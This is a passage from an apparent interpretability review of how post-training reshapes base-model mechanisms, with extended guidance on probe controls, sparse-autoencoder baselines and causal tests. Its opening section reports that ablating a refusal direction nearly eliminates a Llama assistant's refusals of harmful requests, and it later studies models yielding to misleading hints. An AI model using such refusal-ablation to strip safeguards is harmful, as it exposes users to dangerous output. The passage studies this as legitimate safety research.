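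Refusal changed much more. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction in each model from the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests. They ablated this direction on harmful requests or added it on harmless ones. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's assistant.

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after ablation | Harmless requests refused after addition |
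|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| The assistant itself | 1% | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction is therefore almost useless in the finished assistant, which suggests that tuning built a new one. But the base model already refused 21% of harmful requests, and adding its own direction raised its refusals of harmless ones from 1% to 59%. Du and colleagues report that a tuned model's direction also works in the base model, so the base model can already turn that direction into a refusal. Tuning may mainly have changed which requests activate the direction, newly connecting them to a mechanism the base model already had.

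Ai2 tuned the supervised model in this table as part of its Tülu 3 project. The model starts from the same base as Meta's assistant but isn't an earlier stage of it. The transfer between the two models shows that different tuning recipes can produce similar refusal directions.

### Reasoning that the base model could already do

Reasoning models write out long solutions before answering, and can backtrack by abandoning one line of reasoning and trying another. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a direction in Llama-3.1-8B's activations that made a reasoning model derived from it backtrack. Adding the same direction to Llama-3.1-8B itself did not cause backtracking, which matches the prediction for a connected structure.

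In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested how well a base model could perform with help from its reasoning version. They sorted the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result. For each category, they learned a direction that pushed the base model towards the reasoning model's next token. As the base model generated text, they looked for places where the two models predicted different next tokens. There, they used the reasoning model's activations to select a category and added its direction to the base model's activations.

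This recovered an average of 76% of the gap in mathematics accuracy for four models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The paper reports 11% for models trained by supervised fine-tuning on another model's solutions. Its results table gives about 8% for the four such models, and 11% only if a fifth model, which also had reinforcement learning, is included. The contrast holds for models built on the same 32-billion-parameter base.

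| Accuracy on grade-school mathematics | Base | With added directions | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on another model's solutions | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms the base model already has, while supervised fine-tuning installs new ones. Random directions recovered nothing in control tests, so the effect depends on the learned directions. But those directions were trained on the reasoning model's output, so their success shows that a small intervention is enough without showing that the base model already used them. The researchers also acknowledge that the low recovery after supervised fine-tuning may only mean that their method could not find the right directions.

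The clearest way to test whether fine-tuning reuses a structure is to identify that structure before tuning. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) did this for context grounding, the tendency to follow evidence in the prompt over a memorised answer. It estimated a grounding direction in the starting model, then tuned copies of the model in several ways. Interventions based on this direction increased grounding in the starting model and suppressed the later gains from supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

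### Evidence that tuning builds new structure

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) makes one of the most detailed cases that new structure appears during fine-tuning. The researchers added the direction for a concept such as "bread" to a model's residual stream and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The useful measure is the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, since a model that always answers "yes" would have a perfect detection rate.

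The base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in about 40% of trials with one and 42% of trials without one, so it could not tell them apart. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the difference between the two rates was −11.5 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning and +9.8 after DPO. To find out which part of DPO mattered, the researchers trained the supervised checkpoint further on 5,000 preference pairs under different conditions.

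| Further training | Detection minus false positives |
|---|---|
| Standard DPO | +14.4 points |
| DPO with shuffled preferences | +0.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 |

The model had to learn from the contrast between better and worse answers, because training on the preferred answers alone was not enough. The topic made little difference, since each type of data produced some discrimination by itself.

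In the tuned Gemma model, the researchers found "gate" features that promote the answer "no" and switch off when an injection disturbs the activations. Resetting the top gates to the values they take without an injection lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. In the base model, the main gate responded much more weakly, and no layer stood out when MLP blocks were ablated. The paper concludes that the circuit is absent from base models.

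The evidence for the gate doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the gate was weak in the base model but not missing. A few thousand training pairs on unrelated subjects also seem too few to build a complicated circuit from nothing. Adding one learned vector to the tuned model raised detection by 75 percentage points, which the researchers attribute to existing capacity. Much of the circuit's input may therefore have existed before DPO, and the contrast between answers may have strengthened the gate and connected it to the response. Giving the base model a few-shot prompt with correctly answered trials would help test this.

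Other studies find more new structure after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning steadily adds attention heads to reasoning circuits, while during reinforcement learning, heads appear and then drop out. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) trained a crosscoder on base, supervised and reinforcement-trained versions of two Qwen models. Many features were strongly specific to the supervised version and far fewer to the reinforcement-trained one, although crosscoders can make existing features look new.

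*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared circuits directly. The base model's circuit had 297 heads, 51.6% of the model's total. After reinforcement learning, the circuit still contained about 68% of those heads, compared with 52% after supervised fine-tuning. With circuits this large, much of the overlap is due to chance. A random set of 265 heads, the size of the circuit after supervised fine-tuning, would contain 46% of the base heads, and a random set as large as the reinforcement-learning circuit would contain 51%. Supervised fine-tuning therefore left an overlap only slightly above chance. It may have replaced much of the circuit, or the search may have returned many heads of little importance.

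The position paper *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (Hassid, Adi and Schwartz, 2026) reports that models given post-training without any pretraining still achieved far from trivial performance. At least some of what a tuned model can do may therefore come from the tuning data alone, without relying on structure in the base model.

### When tuning teaches the format

Gupta and colleagues, who identified the eight heads for following misleading hints discussed earlier, provide a clear example of the fourth explanation. In chat format, tuning seemed to make four of six models more likely to give in to a hint. But four of the six base models answered almost no questions correctly in that format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. In plain text, which both the base and tuned versions can read, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of the four models.

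Other experiments fit the same explanation. Tuning Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 general examples without hints raised hint-following in chat format to the level of a model trained on 939,000 examples. Even without tuning, placing eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question raised the rate from 22% to 69%. The effect depended on the chat roles. On questions the model could answer correctly either way, it followed the hint 46% of the time after the dialogue turns and never after the same texts without roles. Copying the base model's query and output weights for the relevant heads into tuned models made little difference.

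The final reinforcement-learning stage did more than teach the format, as the effect of hints grew in 12 of 13 comparisons with the DPO stage. In two pairs of checkpoints, the researchers swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers, which moved each model 61 to 73% of the way to the other's susceptibility to suggested answers. Swapping random sets of six layers that didn't contain the heads moved it less than 30%. Reinforcement learning apparently made these models rely more on an existing circuit.

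### Comparing checkpoints fairly

Format is the easiest difference to control. Researchers can test both models with plain text and with the chat template, and give the base model a few examples of the template. The comparison should include only questions that both models answer correctly without the intervention. For patching, the question must have the same tokens in both runs. The patch must align them by token rather than by position, because a template adds tokens and shifts every position after them.

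Changing the prompt can also change which circuit a search finds within one model. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) shows this for different sentence templates in Pythia-160m. In a GPT-2 example from the paper, patching a circuit found on one sentence pushed the prediction for another sentence in the wrong direction. If researchers search for a circuit with plain text in the base model and with chat prompts in the tuned one, they cannot attribute a difference between the circuits to tuning.

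Repeated circuit extractions and repeated training runs give different results, even with identical prompts. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) therefore repeats the extraction and compares the overlap between circuits with the overlap expected by chance. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) measures variation between training runs. It finds that supervised fine-tuning changes features more than DPO does, and that the ranges from four runs of each method don't overlap.

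The data are harder to control because each stage normally uses different data, as Tülu's stages did. For example, supervised fine-tuning may use solutions from another model, while reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts. In the injection experiment, training on the preferred answers alone was a useful control because it used the same text with a different objective. The order of stages also matters. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning moves representations farther from the base model than reinforcement learning does, but that when reinforcement learning starts from a supervised checkpoint, the representations mostly stay near that checkpoint. Anyone who compared only the final model with the base would therefore attribute changes made by supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning.

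Finding no change after fine-tuning doesn't show that the training method leaves a structure intact if the weights changed very little, so researchers should also check the size of the weight change. *The Geometry of Learning* (2026) excluded two published DPO models from its averages because one had barely changed in the matrices it measured and the other was identical to its supervised version to four decimal places. Gupta and colleagues found no increase in hint-following at 70 billion parameters, but that model's reinforcement-learning update was 45 times smaller than the 8-billion-parameter model's.

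Combining parts of two checkpoints can produce behaviour that neither has. *Represented but misread* (2026) joined the first eight layers of the base version of Apertus, an open model, to the upper layers of its tuned version. The hybrid discriminated better than either original. That could mean tuning had damaged the early layers, but the paper warns that joining checkpoints also has effects of its own. Two tests would help to separate these possibilities, one joining the tuned early layers to the base upper layers, and the other making the original swap between two tuning runs that differ only in seed.

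## Telling computation from a correlate of the dataset

A correlate is a pattern that accompanies a property in some dataset but that the model's computation does not use. For example, if the true statements in a test set are all shorter than the false ones, a probe for truth may only be detecting length. Checkpoints show when a pattern appeared, but two arguments for using that date to decide whether the pattern is a correlate both fail, and they lead to opposite conclusions.

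### Two arguments from timing

The first argument dismisses structures that appear late:

1. The structure is absent before the model trains on dataset D and present afterwards.
2. Training on D therefore produced it.
3. A structure that a dataset produced only mirrors that dataset, and the model does not compute with it.
4. So the structure merely reflects D.

Premise 1 may be wrong because the earlier model had a weak, unconnected or format-bound version of the structure that the test missed. Premise 2 may be wrong because something else changed at the same time, such as the learning rate during mid-training. But the argument fails even if both are true, because premise 3 is false. All learned structure comes from some dataset. The trigonometric circuit in Nanda and colleagues' addition network took over only after the network had memorised its training pairs, yet it gave the right answers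 for pairs the network had never seen, which a copy of the training data could not have done. Some computations appear late because they are hard to learn.

The second argument accepts structures that appear early:

1. A probe can read the property at an early checkpoint.
2. A probe can still read it at every later checkpoint.
3. Training removes information that the network does not use.
4. So the network uses the property.

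Premise 3 is false here too. The training loss doesn't penalise harmless information, and each layer adds to the residual stream, so much of the input information stays there. A probe can identify the current word even at step 0, so it can also learn how common that word is. Position can leave a trace as well, because an untrained attention head roughly averages over the preceding tokens, and an average over 500 tokens varies less than an average over five. The benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) reports that probes reached 84% accuracy on the untrained Pythia-1B and 94% on the finished model across its classification tasks, which include identifying a text's topic and telling programming languages apart.

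### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may learn the task instead of reading the answer from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. For a part-of-speech probe, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag. "Dog" might always be a verb and "run" always a preposition. A probe can succeed at this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then defined

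$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}$$

(Xu's measure of attention has the same name but is unrelated.) They tested ELMo, an older language model built from recurrent layers.

| Activations | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained layer 1 | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Trained layer 1 | 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
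| Trained layer 1 | 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Trained layer 2 | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained layers | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units is nearly as good at random tags as at real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The last two rows show why comparing checkpoints by accuracy alone can mislead. In layer 2, training the network raised the linear probe's accuracy by only 0.3 points but raised its selectivity by 10.8. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe relied less on word identity after training. Their untrained network kept ELMo's trained word vectors, which helps explain the probe's high accuracy on it.

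Selectivity also depends on the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one, whereas in ELMo, random tags were easier to learn from untrained layers. Selectivity can therefore change between checkpoints just because words become harder or easier to identify. A checkpoint study should report accuracy on both the real task and the control task, as well as the difference.

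The control task should also resemble the real task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" has a single tag in the control task, while in English it can be a noun or a verb. Pure memorisation is therefore the best strategy for the control task but not for the real one.

Assigning a random label to each word also makes little sense when the property belongs to a whole statement or a step in a solution. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict success or failure from a hidden state. Success rates varied with the state's position, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. As a control, the researchers shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than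 this control. The average difference was 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A probe that only memorises its labels will not be highly selective, but a probe that reads a correlate of the target property can be. If all the true statements in a dataset are short, for example, a probe that reads length will do well on the real labels and badly on random ones. Barez and colleagues' claim that high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property" is therefore too strong.

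### How many bits the labels cost

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even though one needed far more examples to get there. Description-length probing, introduced in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020), measures this difference. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) explains it with a sender and a receiver who both have the activations, while only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both of them train the same probe on everything sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block more cheaply. With $K$ possible labels and $n_1$ items in the first block, the total cost in bits is

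$$L = n_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{b=2}^{B}\;\sum_{i \in \text{block } b} \log_2 p_{b}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the activation for item $i$, $y_i$ is its label, and $p_b$ is the prediction of the probe trained on all blocks before $b$. Here is an invented example with two labels and 1,000 items.

| Block | Items | Bits per label, checkpoint 1 | Bits per label, checkpoint 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
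| 2 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 600 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Total | 1,000 | 565 bits | 350 bits |

A probe trained on all 1,000 items might reach the same accuracy at both checkpoints, but at checkpoint 2 the property is much easier to learn from the activations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes another version, which adds a penalty for the probe's complexity to the penalty for its errors.

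Measuring description length identifies properties that a probe can extract only with a lot of data. But a simple correlate, such as a marker that appears in every true statement, is easy to learn, so its description length is especially short.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

The untrained checkpoint is the natural baseline for any result that may come from the input or the architecture. It is as necessary for feature dictionaries as for probes.

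Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. To score the features automatically, they prompted a language model to describe what activates a feature, then prompted it again to use that description to pick out the tokens where the feature is active. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones, especially in the larger models. The scores fell to near chance only when every occurrence of a token received fresh random noise as its input vector.

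Features in the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. Heap and colleagues suggest that language already has a sparse structure, which random layers preserve or amplify, but they leave open which effect matters more. They also found that random weights scaled to match the trained ones gave results closer to the trained model than the step-0 weights did, so step 0 may be too easy a baseline for some measures.

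Some measures do distinguish trained from random networks. *SAEBench* trained dictionaries on the first and last checkpoints of Pythia-1B. The automatic descriptions scored only slightly higher for the trained model, but its dictionaries were much better at classifying texts using a few features. Part of that advantage comes from the trained model's better activations.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked whether a feature reappears when the dictionary is retrained. They trained 96 dictionaries on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the initial weights. About half the features in a dictionary had a close match in at least 95% of the others. On a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of these stable features collapsed, though feature descriptions could still score highly. In the trained model, removing stable features harmed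 predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

A method that doesn't use dictionaries gives a similar result. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features in the raw dimensions of untrained models. Of 175 features, 11 reached the threshold in Mistral and none did in Qwen or Gemma. The average scores were still above chance, which the paper attributes to similarities between token vectors that survive random layers.

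Even on a trained model, good scores don't show that a dictionary has found the model's own features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested dictionaries with some parts kept random. On Gemma 2 2B, these scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's answers, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for normal dictionaries. One version was only partly random, because its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, which left up to 36% of each direction's squared length free to adapt. Still, on artificial data with known features, three of four standard designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features.

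Some of the features Ge and colleagues found in Pythia were already there at step 0, before any training, so researchers who follow dictionary features across checkpoints should not treat a plausible label as evidence of learning.

### Separating a property from its companions

None of these baselines removes a correlate that is present in every example, so researchers have to change the examples. A new template, which is a sentence frame the probe was not trained on, reveals reliance on fixed wording or layout. New vocabulary reveals reliance on memorised names and nouns. A new generator, which is a different program for producing the examples, reveals reliance on regularities that the first program built into all its templates, such as always mentioning the right answer first.

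*Hidden APIs in Language Models* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared several such changes. Its method for detecting a shared state worked best with new operations on familiar material, less well with new combinations of operations or new generators, and worst with a new family of tasks. Success on one new template is therefore weak evidence that a result will hold for other kinds of text.

Another control uses pairs of inputs with the same answer but different underlying states. For example, "Ana has six pears and Ben has four" and "Ana has nine pears and Ben has two" give the same answer to "Who has more?" A probe that seems to decode the difference between the amounts may only be decoding the upcoming answer, "Ana", in which case it cannot distinguish the two texts. Ma and colleagues also use pairs that share the current answer but have different correct responses to later questions.

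### Matched ablations, seeds and repeated tests

Ablation also needs a baseline, such as the matched random sets that Li and Subramani used on OLMo 2 1B and other models. For a single direction, the baseline should be random directions that account for a similar share of the variance, because removing a direction along which activations hardly vary changes almost nothing.

Detecting accidents of one training run requires training the language model itself with different seeds. Retraining a dictionary or probe on the same checkpoint only shows whether the measurement is repeatable.

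Searching many heads at many checkpoints also produces false discoveries. Pythia 1B has 128 heads, so a study of ten checkpoints makes 1,280 tests. If no head had any effect, about 64 of them would still pass at the usual 5% level. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and accepts the first $k$, where $k$ is the largest rank for which

$$p_{(k)} \leq 0.05 \times \frac{k}{m}$$

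If 40 tests pass, the largest of their p-values must be below about 0.0016. On average, at most 5% of the accepted results will be false. The correction works for independent tests and for many kinds of positively correlated tests.

Repeated testing also makes onsets look earlier than they are. Suppose a researcher tests one head at 20 checkpoints before it has any real effect. At the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%, if the tests are independent. Retesting the first positive checkpoint on new examples would remove most of these errors.

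### A probe for verified statements

An invented example shows how the controls work together. Each prompt contains a short record and a statement, which counts as verified if the record supports it. Half of the statements are verified. A linear probe on the final token's activations classifies 55% of the statements correctly at initialisation, 62% late in pretraining and 93% after instruction tuning.

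With 1,000 test items, 55% is about three standard errors above chance, so even the random network carries a little useful information, perhaps because supported statements share more words with the record. The late jump could mean that the tuned model checks statements against the record. But if a line beginning "Source:" usually appears above verified statements in both the tuning data and the probe's examples, the model may only have learned to carry the presence of that line to the final token.

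The researchers run five further tests. For the control task, they give each person named in the records a random label. For the ablation, they remove the probe's direction and measure how often the model correctly answers "confirmed" or "not confirmed" on prompts without source lines. The table gives two possible sets of results.

| Test after tuning | Used representation | Correlate of the format |
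|---|---|---|
| Probe, original examples | 93% | 93% |
| Probe, random label for each person | 56% | 57% |
| Probe, new template without source lines | 89% | 52% |
| Probe, source lines only above unsupported statements | 86% | 9% |
| Model's answers, intact | 91% | 91% |
| Model's answers, random direction ablated | 89% | 90% |
| Model's answers, probe's direction ablated | 58% | 90% |

Selectivity is 37 points in the first case and 36 in the second, so the control task rules out memorisation of names in both, but only the new template distinguishes the two cases. The 9% score is the most informative result because a probe that detects no signal would score about 50%, while one that relies on the source line gets nearly every item wrong when the line moves to the unsupported statements.

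In the first case, ablating the probe's direction removes 33 of the 41 points by which the model's answers exceed chance, while ablating a random direction removes two. The tuned model therefore depends on this direction, and the direction still tracks verification when the format changes. These results don't show that tuning created the representation, since the base model may have had it in another form.

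In the second case, the direction tracks the source line. The model still answers 91% of the prompts correctly, so it must get the answer some other way, which another probe might reveal.

Real results may be mixed. If the probe worked on the new template but ablation had no effect, the model might have a second copy of the information, or it might not use the copy that was ablated. If the probe had reached 90% on the control task, its original 93% would be weak evidence about the model.

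### How causal tests mislead

Ablation and patching can also give wrong answers, in at least three ways.

An intervention can create activations that the model never normally produces. Suppose a head writes +3 for singular nouns and −3 for plural ones. Replacing its output with the average gives 0, which is within the normal range but never occurs on real sentences. This could activate a neuron that responds only to values near 0, and any damage that neuron caused would be unrelated to grammar. Patching can also combine two normal values that never occur together. Researchers can reduce the problem by using values recorded on other real inputs, comparing the size of the changed activation with normal ones, and checking that unrelated tasks still work. When they add a direction to steer the model, they should start with small amounts and see whether the effect grows smoothly.

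Other parts of the network can compensate for an ablated one. Suppose a head adds 2.0 nats to the model's preference for the right verb, and a backup head adds 0.3. When the first head is ablated, the backup's contribution rises to 1.7, so the preference drops by only 0.6 nats and the first head looks unimportant. If researchers hold the backup at its original value during the ablation, the preference drops by the full 2.0 nats. Ablating both heads together also helps, as long as researchers compare the damage with that from ablating a random pair.

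A direction can also change the output without being what the model normally uses. Take an activation with two coordinates. The first is +1 for verified statements and −1 for others, but later layers ignore it. The second stays at 0 on all these prompts, although the model would answer "not confirmed" if it fell below −0.5. Normally some other part of the network decides the answer. A researcher patches along the diagonal between the two coordinates, from an unsupported statement into a verified one:

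$$(1, 0) \;\xrightarrow{\;\text{patch along } (1,1)/\sqrt{2}\;}\; (0, -1)$$

The patch changes the answer because it moves the second coordinate, which was 0 in both runs. The diagonal passes a probe test because it contains the first coordinate and passes the patching test because it contains the second, even though the model never used the diagonal to carry the information.

Patching the whole activation exposes the mistake, because it gives (−1, 0) and leaves the answer unchanged. Researchers should therefore not trust a patch along one direction if patching the whole activation at the same place has no effect. They can also trace the path from the direction to the answer. In Ma and colleagues' main experiments, blocking the proposed paths removed 75% of the effect, while blocking comparable paths elsewhere removed 15%.

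One can also test a method on models whose organisation is known in advance. Ma and colleagues trained 16 small transformers, each built in one of four ways, and their method correctly identified the organisation of 14. It wrongly reported a shared state in one of the 12 models that had none. With so few models, the true error rate could still be above 30%.

### A standard of evidence

The evidence for a structure can be ordered roughly by strength.

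| Level | Evidence | Claim it permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Readable | A simple probe beats the control task and the untrained checkpoint on unseen examples | The activations carry information that predicts the property in this kind of text |
| 2. Used | Ablation does more damage than a matched random ablation, and patching moves the answer | The model's answers on these prompts depend on this part |
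| 3. Used on new data | The same part, chosen beforehand, passes the causal tests with new templates, vocabulary and generators | The model uses a representation of the property across this range of inputs |
| 4. Used by several operations | Researchers locate the representation with one operation, change it, and see the answers to other operations change accordingly | These operations read a shared state |
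| 5. Needed for learning | Suppressing the structure during training prevents or delays the ability, more than a similar constraint elsewhere does | The structure contributes to learning the ability in this training setup |

In the invented example, the first set of results meets the ablation requirement for level 2 but lacks the required patching test. Level 3 would also require causal tests with new vocabulary and a new generator. The second set reaches level 1, and only for the source line.

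Level 5 concerns the training process, so it doesn't automatically include the levels below it. A structure might be needed early in training and unused later, as Yao and colleagues suggest for the early agreement circuit. A finished model can also depend on a structure that it could have learned to do without. At every level, the claim covers only one training run until someone repeats the test on other seeds.
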